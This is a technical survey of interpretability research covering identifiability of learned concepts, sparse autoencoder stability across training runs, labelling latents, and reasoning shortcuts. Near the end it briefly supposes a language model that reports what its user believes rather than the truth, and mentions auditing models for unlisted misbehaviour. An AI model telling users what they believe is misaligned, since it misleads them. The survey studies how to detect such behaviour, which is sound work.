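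*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the result holds even with infinite data but does not account for structure that real data may have, so a particular method might still naturally settle on the right concepts. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the proof applies only to independent concepts, but that a similar result probably holds for dependent ones.

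So the theorem shows that successful unsupervised extraction depends on assumptions about both the method and the data, not that extraction always fails. Similarly, choosing between "green" and "grue" required a preference that observing emeralds couldn't determine.

### Assumptions that make concepts unique

Squires and Ravikumar work through three sets of assumptions that are strong enough.

**Independent, non-Gaussian concepts with linear mixing.** Suppose size and brightness are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The data form the four corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees moves the corners to (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). If the first number isn't zero, the second must be, so the rotated concepts are no longer independent and the assumptions rule them out. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the network mixes independent concepts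 linearly without losing information, and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the data determine the concepts except for their order, sign and variance. Squires and Ravikumar state that only the order remains open once the variance is fixed, but the sign does too, since swapping "large" with "small" changes nothing in the data.

**Distinct Gaussian clusters.** Here each input has one concept, and each concept produces a Gaussian cloud of vectors with its own centre or shape. A sum of such clouds can't be rewritten as a sum of different ones, so the clusters are unique apart from their numbering. This is encouraging for the clustering methods described earlier, but real clusters need not be Gaussian. Dalvi and colleagues report that BERT's clusters had irregular shapes. Covering one such cluster may take several Gaussians.

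**Sparse dictionaries.** Suppose each vector is a weighted sum of at most s directions from a dictionary. The dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2s, the directions are unique up to order and scale.

The earlier dictionary for "German", "footballer" and "musician" shows why the condition matters. Any two of its three directions are independent, but all three lie in a plane, so its spark is 3. That satisfies the condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2. With two active concepts, any three directions spread around the circle could rebuild every vector, so the data don't determine the original three.

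The number 2s comes from comparing two descriptions of the same vector. If each description uses at most s directions, subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of at most 2s directions that equals zero. If every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, all the weights in that sum must be zero, so the two descriptions are the same.

We still need to show that the directions are unique. Suppose a larger space lets all three concepts have linearly independent directions. German footballers then fill one plane and German musicians another, and the two planes meet in a single line, the direction for "German". Any other dictionary that explains the data with equally short sums must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines.

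### The intersection theorem

All three results follow from a theorem that reduces uniqueness to comparing two sets. Imagine recoding the concepts, for example by rotating them, swapping two or squaring one. A recoding could escape notice only if it meets two conditions:

1. The recoded concepts still have a distribution that the assumptions allow.
2. An allowed mixing process can turn the recoded concepts into the same data as before.

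The ambiguities that remain are the recodings that both conditions allow. If all of these are harmless, the concepts are identifiable. When the concepts are independent and the mixing is linear, the linearity condition allows every invertible linear recoding, while independence allows some of these and also many nonlinear ones. Both conditions allow rotations and reflections, but no other recodings. Ruling out Gaussian concepts leaves only changes of order and sign.

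The theorem applies only if every mixing process considered adds the same kind of noise. This excludes the birdsong example, where one model has noise and the other has none. In practice, somebody has to decide how much noise there is before asking whether the concepts are unique.

### Why sparse autoencoders fall short

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a few directions, as the dictionary result assumes, but its training doesn't enforce the spark condition. Random directions would almost certainly meet this condition, but learned directions aren't random. If a network places the days of the week on a circle, and the autoencoder gives each day its own latent in that plane, any three of these latents are linearly dependent. The spark of the whole dictionary is then at most 3, regardless of its other latents.

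Squires and Ravikumar suggest training as usual and checking the condition afterwards. Computing the spark exactly is impractical for a large dictionary. It is easier to compute the lower bound 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions of length 1. But in a dictionary of 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0146. The bound therefore can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 34 active latents, and the dictionaries of this size that Bhalla and colleagues trained used at least 64.

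The encoder is also a problem because it is usually just one linear step followed by a cut-off. Requiring such a simple encoder to recover the concepts restricts the concepts and the mixing process jointly, but the intersection theorem needs a separate restriction on each. Squires and Ravikumar propose treating the simple encoder as an approximation to the correct one.

The theorem also assumes that the model fits the data exactly. Sparse autoencoders always leave some error, and two quite different dictionaries might leave almost the same amount. Squires and Ravikumar list this as an open issue, and it seems to me the most serious one, since it applies to every real dictionary.

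### Hierarchies of discrete concepts

The results so far concern flat lists of concepts, but symbols often form hierarchies, with "collie" under "dog". *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which unlabelled pictures determine a whole hierarchy of discrete concepts.

In their model, a picture depends on discrete concepts, such as the shape of a dog's ears, and on continuous attributes, such as lighting. They assume that the picture preserves all of this information and that the continuous attributes vary without gaps. The possible pictures for each combination of discrete concepts then form a connected sheet that touches no other sheet. A method with unlimited data could work out which sheet a picture belongs to, and so which combination of concepts it shows.

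The next step is to separate the combination into individual concepts. This requires further conditions, because two yes-or-no concepts can always be merged into one concept with four values. Kong and colleagues rule this out by requiring the most finely divided model that fits. They also require that, of any two concepts, each affects some part of the picture that the other doesn't.

The paper derives the higher levels from statistical dependence. Suppose a dog's eyes and coat are related only through its breed. Then the table of how often each kind of eye occurs with each kind of coat is a sum of tables, one per breed, in which eyes and coat are independent. Under the paper's conditions, the number of breeds equals the smallest number of such tables that add up to the full table.

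On nine artificial hierarchies, the method scored 0.93 to 0.98 out of 1 for recovering the structure, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an older method that can't represent the higher levels. These tests used data built to suit the theory. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives no direct guarantee for real image generators. The assumption about gaps also limits where the theory applies, since neighbouring sounds in speech, for example, often have no gap between them.

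For discrete data, such as text or DNA, *Bayesian Pyramids* (2021) proves identifiability for hierarchies with fewer hidden variables at each higher level. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that textual concepts at every level are identifiable up to relabelling, again under stated conditions. Its proof works upwards from the text, at each level finding which variables belong together, then treating two combinations of their values as the same concept if they lead to the same predictions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a guarantee for discrete concepts from next-word prediction.

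*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. Its data come from an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol can produce several different groups of symbols at the level below, and each group has only one possible parent. The algorithm clusters the groups by the contexts in which they occur, replaces each group with its cluster number, and repeats the process one level up. This is close to what Elman did with words, but the paper also proves that its method recovers the hidden symbols. The proof assumes a regular tree and a known number of symbols at each level, neither of which ordinary language provides.

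### Training again with a different seed

Experiments are needed to measure how much a method's results vary, even when theory shows that the method lacks a guarantee. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights.

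Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one using an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. This threshold is fairly generous because it allows two directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart, but unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular.

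For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. The figure was 42% for a smaller dictionary of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M. Training more copies on Pythia increased the proportion of latents with a match only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might never find the country-name concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

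They attribute the variation to the loss having many local minima, so training gets stuck in different places. As with k-means, running the training again may find a better dictionary. This problem differs from a lack of identifiability, in which several dictionaries are equally good and more runs won't show which one to choose.

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined more closely what changes between runs. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar direction. They used the same threshold of 0.7 but compared only decoder directions.

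About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of words and word fragments compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

To measure how much the unstable latents mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off stable latents with switching off four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. For somebody who wants a summary of what the network is doing, this makes instability less worrying than the 30% figure implies. The result is less reassuring for somebody who needs a particular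 rare concept.

The unstable directions also occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and their main dimensions in one run accounted well for the unstable directions in another. The runs seem to find the same region of the space but divide it differently, like the two ways of drawing axes through a round cloud.

An artificial example from Gerasimov and colleagues shows how this could happen. Their dictionary had 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 directions outside the plane almost perfectly. The runs also found much the same plane, but latents for the 20 directions in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary had a spark of 3, far too low for the uniqueness theorem to apply when eight directions are active at once. Most of the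 dictionary was still recoverable, so a failed spark condition may affect only part of a dictionary.

The results are less clear in a real model than in the artificial example. In GPT-2, the unstable directions covered the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, which is large for a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their example shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises that way.

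They also trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score well. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that someone looking only at the descriptions would miss.

### Sparsity and training length

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how stability depends on the number of active latents, k, and on the length of training. They used a small model, Pythia 70M, with dictionaries of 8,192 latents and three seeds for each setting. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After training on a billion words and word fragments, they found:

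| Active latents (k) | Latents in regular use | Stable latents, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Most latents at k = 256 were never active, but this doesn't fully explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the active latents were stable. The uniqueness theorem may explain the rest. Vectors in this model have 512 numbers, so no dictionary can have a spark above 513, and 256 is the largest k to which the theorem could apply. A dictionary that only approximately fits the data has no margin for error there. The number of dead latents suggests that training also went badly, so the theorem may not be the main reason.

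Longer training raised the stable share of latents at the two lower settings. At k = 64, it rose from 15% after 50 million words and fragments to 76% after a billion. These figures exclude rarely active latents and those that matched in only one of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion words and fragments and found that the unstable share stopped falling at about 8%.

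Lim and colleagues also found that a latent's stability can be predicted from a single run. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. This surprised the researchers, who had expected crowded regions to give latents more freedom to rotate.

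The matches might occur only because a crowded region always contains some direction close enough to count. One test of this explanation was whether matched latents were active on the same words. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar latent, so the matches seem to be real, at least for stable latents.

All three studies gave every run its data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match. A team that trained its own dictionary on freshly shuffled text might therefore see less agreement than these studies found.

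### Attempts to improve stability

The simplest change is to use a different kind of sparse autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, with similar numbers of active latents:

| Version | Active latents | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
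| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The original L1 penalty is by far the most stable but reconstructs the vectors less accurately. Hierarchical TopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents, looks like a better compromise. Compared with TopK, it loses less than two points of explained variation and cuts the unstable share by more than two thirds.

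Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variation as an ordinary one. This is a practical solution for anyone with the compute for several runs. It selects concepts that are already stable, so it doesn't make the unstable ones easier to identify.

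Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squares of the autoencoder's weights. Among latents that remained usable, the share that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one dictionary. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less sharply, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would achieve much of the same effect, but they did not test this.

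Jedryszek and Crook's starting figure of under 2% is also strange, because Lim and colleagues found 64% on the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook defined a match more strictly, but fewer than 10% of their latents passed even when they compared only decoder directions. Their dictionary was twice as large and allowed fewer active latents, and other training details may have differed. Whatever the cause, a stability rate describes the whole training recipe, not just the language model.

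### Unique concepts that people don't use

A method that returns the same concepts on every run might still return ones that people wouldn't choose. For example, height and weight are correlated in people, so a method that assumes concepts are independent can't return both. If its other assumptions hold, it will instead return a unique pair of independent quantities, perhaps something like overall size and build. A doctor who wanted a rule about weight would then have to reconstruct weight from that pair.

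A method can also merge concepts that people keep apart if they always occur together in the data. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, prove a uniqueness result for hierarchies of visual concepts, using the text that accompanies the pictures and assuming that each concept has few connections to others. In their example, a knight and a horse always appear together, so a method learns them as one concept. Separating them requires pictures of knights on foot or horses without riders. Without such pictures, "knight on a horse" is the correct concept for the data, and retraining with another seed won't split it.

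## Whether the units mean what people take them to mean

A latent that reappears in every training run can still mislead someone who uses it in a rule. Suppose a person names it "horse". It may respond to brown animals instead, or to a mixture of things that no human concept covers. It may also respond only to horses but have no effect on the network's output.

There are three separate questions: whether a unit matches any human concept, whether its name is right, and whether the network uses it. A good result on one is only weak evidence about the others.

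### How units get their names

The simplest method is to show people inputs that activate a unit and ask what they have in common. Annotators did roughly this with BERT's clusters. This is too slow for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, so language models now do most of the naming. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the usual routine. GPT-4o-mini reads passages in which the activating word is marked and writes a description. It then uses that description to predict which new passages activate the latent.

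The name a language model gives a latent depends on which passages it is shown. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the strongest examples for a latent are often nearly identical, so the language model describes their shared wording. If the five strongest passages are all copies of one soup recipe, a latent for cooking might be named "soup". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest passages and adds five from each quarter of the latent's activation range.

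A unit can also have one name for what triggers it and another for its effect on the output. *SAE Interprets MoE* calculates which words a latent makes more or less likely, and names the latent "Say X" or "Don't Say X" when that describes it best. The "John" neuron described earlier would have a clear name of this kind, even though text about gospels and text about password crackers both trigger it.

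Researchers can also check whether a unit is coherent before anyone names it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives a language model five passages, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asks for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation range, so the test can show whether weak activations are as coherent as strong ones. But the four passages might share only a spelling pattern, so passing the test doesn't show that the latent matches a useful concept.

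### Scores that reward the wrong name

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how a wrong name can get a perfect score. Its example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the name. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

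| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing people only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether its name fits amounts to measuring recall, the share of those inputs that the name covers. If a unit responds to pets, this test can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because bears, monkeys and flamingos never appear among the examples. Precision, the share of inputs covered by the name that activate the unit, has the opposite weakness. The name "dog" gets a perfect score because every dog activates the unit, even though the name leaves out other pets.

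Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. They took a correct name and either deleted half of its matches at random, making it too narrow, or added false matches, making it too broad. A score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tested passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

One measure that failed was AUC, the chance that an active input scores higher than an inactive one. Suppose a neuron is active on only the 10 pictures of pets in a set of 10,000, and another 10 pictures show other animals. Changing the neuron's label from "pet" to "animal" lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, but lowers AUC only from 1 to 0.9995, because nearly all of the inactive pictures contain no animal.

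Testing a name on the strongest examples plus some random ones has the same problem, because random pictures seldom include a bear. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder examples, in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. For the pet neuron, these examples might well be pictures of bears.

### Names from a knowledge base

Names can also come from an existing list of concepts. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used about two million classes from Wikipedia to name 64 neurons in an image network. The network was supervised, having learned from labels for ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, but the naming method would work the same way on any unit.

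For each neuron, the researchers collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in each picture. A logic program searched the Wikipedia classes for a class or combination of classes that fitted the first group but not the second. The score for the result, called coverage, is the share of pictures in the two groups that it sorts correctly.

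Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each name and ran the new pictures through the network. These are some of the results, where "active" means at least 80% of the neuron's maximum:

| Name | Coverage | Active on new pictures for this name | Active on new pictures for other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
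| Road | 0.984 | 100% | 73.9% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

"Plank and casserole" fitted the original pictures almost perfectly, yet only 3 of the 80 new pictures activated the neuron. Coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron, so it did not reveal this failure. It leaves out pictures with middling activation and counts correctly excluded pictures as successes. If 10 pictures activate a neuron strongly and 990 barely activate it, a name that fits no picture has a coverage of 0.99. With two million classes to try, some will also fit by chance.

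Some of these failures may be due to the new pictures rather than the names. A web search for "casserole" probably returns close-ups of food, which look very different from photographs of kitchens.

Dalal and colleagues treat the names as hypotheses and confirm one if at least 80% of new pictures matching the name activate the neuron. This test rejects "plank and casserole" but accepts "road", even though the "road" neuron is also active on most other pictures. If 5% of all pictures showed roads, only about 7% of the pictures that activated this neuron would show one. They also test whether a neuron responds more strongly to pictures matching its name than to others, but a neuron could pass that test and still be nearly useless as a symbol for "road".

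### Letting a rule choose the names

In *Embed2Sym*, Aspis, Broda and colleagues use a known rule to name clusters. Their main example is adding handwritten digits. Each training example is a pair of pictures labelled only with their sum, such as a 3 and a 4 labelled "7".

Embed2Sym first trains an ordinary network with two parts. One part turns each picture of a digit into a vector, and the other predicts the sum of two digits from their vectors. K-means then sorts the vectors into ten clusters. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign the digits 0 to 9 to these clusters, and a logic solver searches for the assignment that gets the most sums right. Clustering the vectors and assigning the digits together needed only 100 of the 30,000 training examples. The system then discards the second part of the network and applies the rule for addition to the digits assigned to the clusters.

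Adding the rule barely changed the accuracy for single digits, from 97.4% with the network alone to 97.7%. For four-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 91.6%. For 15-digit numbers, the network alone got no sums right, while Embed2Sym got 66.4%. That is about the most its digit recognition allows, because it identified 98.6% of digits correctly and had to get all 30 right in each sum. Once the clusters have names, the same system can also multiply without further training.

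The network did learn from labels, though for sums rather than digits, so training favored separating the digits. A network trained only to reconstruct the pictures might have grouped them by slant or thickness, and then no assignment of names to the groups would have worked. Embed2Sym also requires the number of clusters to be set in advance.

The names were worse in another task with a less informative rule, where the only label was whether a given digit appeared in a set of pictures. With 20 pictures per set, the network answered correctly 99.5% of the time, but Embed2Sym identified only 90.5% of the individual digits. Aspis and colleagues also warn against treating the method as an explanation, since it doesn't show why the network put a picture in a particular cluster.

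### Right answers from wrong meanings

Naming by rule works only if one set of names fits the rule better than all the others. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, July 2026) reviews the reasoning shortcuts that occur otherwise. In a reasoning shortcut, a system gives correct answers that follow its rules, but its symbols have the wrong meanings.

Suppose a network learns from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and reads each digit separately. It could read all four digits correctly, or it could read every 4 as 3, every 5 as 6, every 3 as 1 and every 2 as 4. The sums would then be 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers would still be right. If a digit can have any value from 0 to 9, there are ten ways to make 9 and six ways to make 5, which gives 60 possible readings. Only one of them is correct, but all 60 get the same training score.

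Extra information can remove the wrong readings:

| What the network also has to satisfy | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60 |
| Different digits must have different values | 36 |
| It must say whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| It must give the product as well as the sum | 4 |
| It must give the product and say which digit is larger | 1 |
| It must also get 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 right | 1 |
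| Labels for the digits 3 and 4 | 1 |

Swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products, so Marconato and colleagues are wrong to state that learning both leaves only the correct reading. The comparison removes these swaps.

More examples often help. If the data contain every pair of digits, the sums (0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and so on) determine each digit, as long as the network reads the digits separately. This is why Embed2Sym's addition task was not ambiguous. But for some rules, no amount of data is enough. If the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always answer correctly.

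The same thing can happen in more serious applications. In one of the paper's examples, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two will still stop for both. If somebody then uses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive at pedestrians.

### What removes reasoning shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but this takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of them. A version that needs fewer labels attaches each concept to a few labelled examples and assigns each new input to the nearest concept. According to Marconato and colleagues, this can in theory work as well as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters.

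Several remedies need no concept labels. Designers can add rules that distinguish the concepts, or train the network on a second task that shares them. They can make the network process each object separately, so that it can't attach one object's properties to another. They can also require it to reconstruct its input from the concepts, which makes it less likely to give two digits the same value. In the toy example, this requirement would leave 36 of the 60 readings. Reconstruction is much harder for street scenes than for handwritten digits.

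None of these is reliable in every setting. Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on the driving data, including concept labels, and none prevented all the shortcuts.

Training several networks and comparing their concepts can sometimes reveal a shortcut that task accuracy can't. If one network's "red light" includes pedestrians and another's doesn't, at least one is wrong. The bears method trains 5 to 10 networks, encourages them to differ, and averages their predictions, so the average has low confidence on concepts where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

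Marconato and colleagues point out that letting a network learn its own concepts and renaming them afterwards works only if the learned concepts correspond one to one with the intended ones. Renaming can fix a network that has swapped 4 and 5, but it cannot separate them if the network has learned a single concept for both.

A reasoning program can succeed even if its unsupervised concepts don't have the meanings people take them to have. For example, swapping every 1 with every 2 in a solved visual Sudoku leaves the puzzle valid, so the solution doesn't show which code stands for which digit.

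### Comparison with concepts that people chose

A more direct way to test whether units match human concepts is to compare them with concepts from a model trained on labels. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models. Both methods learn directions in the network's representation space and combine them in zero or positive amounts. All the vectors these combinations can produce form a cone. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, the cone contains (2, 3) but not (−1, 1).

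If a sparse autoencoder has found the human concepts, their directions should lie in or near its cone, and combining a few latents should produce each one. Coverage measures how much of the human concepts' directions the cone can reproduce. (This is unrelated to the coverage that Dalal and colleagues measured.) Rocchi and colleagues also measured how well the latents' activations predict those of the human concepts (R²), and how often the two methods have the same concepts among their 20 most active on a picture (F1).

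As a check, they compared trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones that had random directions:

| Image network and data | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The random directions had much higher coverage, perhaps because they spread out widely, while trained ones concentrate where the data are. In the earlier toy dictionary, for example, positive combinations of the three evenly spaced directions can reach every point in the plane, so their cone would contain any concept, including meaningless ones.

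R² is better but not perfect, since the random autoencoder still scored 0.85 on birds. A prediction that combines thousands of latents can be accurate even if no single latent matches a concept. F1 is more relevant to choosing symbols, and it was low even for the trained autoencoders.

Rocchi and colleagues conclude that the trained autoencoders align better with human concepts, which is true on most of their measures. They favour the L1 and JumpReLU versions partly for their high coverage, but on birds with DINOv2 both versions had a coverage of 0.75, about the same as the random directions (0.74). The two versions' higher R² is a better reason to favour them.

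The comparison can show that an autoencoder has missed a concept on the human list, but not that the remaining latents are wrong, because the list is incomplete. Rocchi and colleagues treat it only as a partial reference.

### Removing and changing units

A unit may match a human concept and have the right name, but not affect the network's output. The usual test is to set the unit to zero and see what changes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by how much damage zeroing them does, then compares the names of the 100 most important with those of 100 chosen at random.

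If changing a unit disrupts a network, that alone doesn't show what the unit means, because almost any change to the network's vectors can disrupt it. Garg and colleagues found this when they removed an unrelated code from Qwen2.5. A stronger test is to change a unit and predict a specific new output, as McCoy and colleagues did when they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer.

Removing units one at a time can also miss important ones. Suppose the car that stops for pedestrians or red lights sees both. Removing either "pedestrian" or "red light" doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough to stop the car, so both concepts seem to contribute nothing. The opposite test starts with no concepts and inserts one at a time. Each is then enough to stop the car, so each gets full credit. If stopping counts as 1, the credits add up to 0 under removal and 2 under insertion, but the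 actual output is 1.

### How much of the output the concepts account for

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, ask how well a whole set of concepts accounts for a model's output. An encoder extracts the concepts from a vector inside the network, a decoder rebuilds the vector from them, and the rest of the network continues from the rebuilt version. They define three errors:

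- **Reconstruction error** is the typical distance between the original and rebuilt vectors.
- **Fidelity error** is the typical difference between the network's original output and its output from the rebuilt vector.
- **Completeness error** is what would remain if we replaced everything after the concepts with the best possible way of calculating the original output from them.

They prove that

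completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the most that the output can change when the vector moves by a distance of 1. The first part holds because the decoder and the rest of the network are one way of calculating the output from the concepts, so the best way can't be worse.

Suppose the rest of the network computes the score 3a + 4b from a vector (a, b). L is then 5, the length of (3, 4). If the rebuilt vector is off by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5, the score is off by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which equals the limit of 5 × 0.5. If it is off by (0.4, −0.3), also a distance of 0.5, the two changes cancel and the score is right. Good reconstruction therefore guarantees a similar output, but poor reconstruction may also produce one.

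In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fidelity error just before the final layer was only about a quarter of the limit, and slightly earlier in the network it was about a tenth. These figures barely changed with the extraction method, such as k-means or a sparse autoencoder, or with the number of concepts (5, 25 or 50).

The framework also shows that removal and insertion give each concept the same credit if the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant. The credits and the constant then add up to the output exactly. The two tests disagreed on the rule for stopping the car because that rule isn't a weighted sum.

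Even then, the credits describe the network as it runs on the rebuilt vectors. If an autoencoder has dropped something that the original network relies on, the credits can add up exactly and still omit it. Anyone who reports which concepts were responsible for an output should also report the fidelity error, which measures this gap.

A set of concepts can be complete without meaning anything to people. The raw neurons of a layer reproduce its vector perfectly, so they have none of the three kinds of error. The same is true if we replace size and brightness with the rotated pair from the earlier example. Kůr and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't cover meaning, which needs a separate test.

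*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a similar objection to a newer method that describes a vector in ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model writes the description, and another rebuilds the vector from it. If the reconstruction succeeds, the text must contain enough information to identify the vector, but it may still misdescribe what the vector does, just as a shelf number identifies a library book without describing its contents.

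## Why researchers give up labels, and what it costs

Naming a unit after training is unreliable, as "plank and casserole" showed. A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid the problem, because people choose and label each concept before training. Researchers usually justify working without labels by arguing that labels are too expensive or impossible to get, that they restrict a search to what people already have in mind, or that a network may have learned concepts people lack.

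### Labels that nobody can supply

The argument from cost is that training a network to recognise a concept takes examples that people have marked as having it or lacking it, and for many concepts such examples are expensive or don't exist. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *CBM-Bench*, a comparison of concept bottleneck models. They needed pictures labelled with the class, the concepts and where each concept appears. They used three datasets and list the shortage of such data as a limitation. One of the three, PartImageNet, has labels for only 40 concepts to cover 158 classes.

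The high cost of labels is a reason to use fewer of them, not to give them up. Labels are getting cheaper because vision-language models can now label pictures, and a good representation reduces the number needed. Neural Concept Binder's codes, for instance, worked fairly well with 20 labelled examples.

But some concepts are hard to label no matter how much one spends. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of distinguishing a model that reports what it thinks is true from one that reports what it thinks its user believes. Both give the same answer whenever the two beliefs agree. When the beliefs differ, a labeller would have to know what the model believes, which is what the detector was supposed to detect.

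Marks and colleagues tried a simpler case, a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied on gender as a misleading clue. They switched off the sparse autoencoder latents that concerned gender, which required no labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the success less impressive. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that the problem would arise often in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

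I think the argument is good for concepts like a model's beliefs, where there are no obvious words to delete, but the biographies don't show that the method works for those concepts.

### Looking for behaviour nobody listed

A detector trained on labelled examples can only find the concepts that were labelled. This is fine for sorting birds by species, but somebody auditing a language model before its release also wants to find misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

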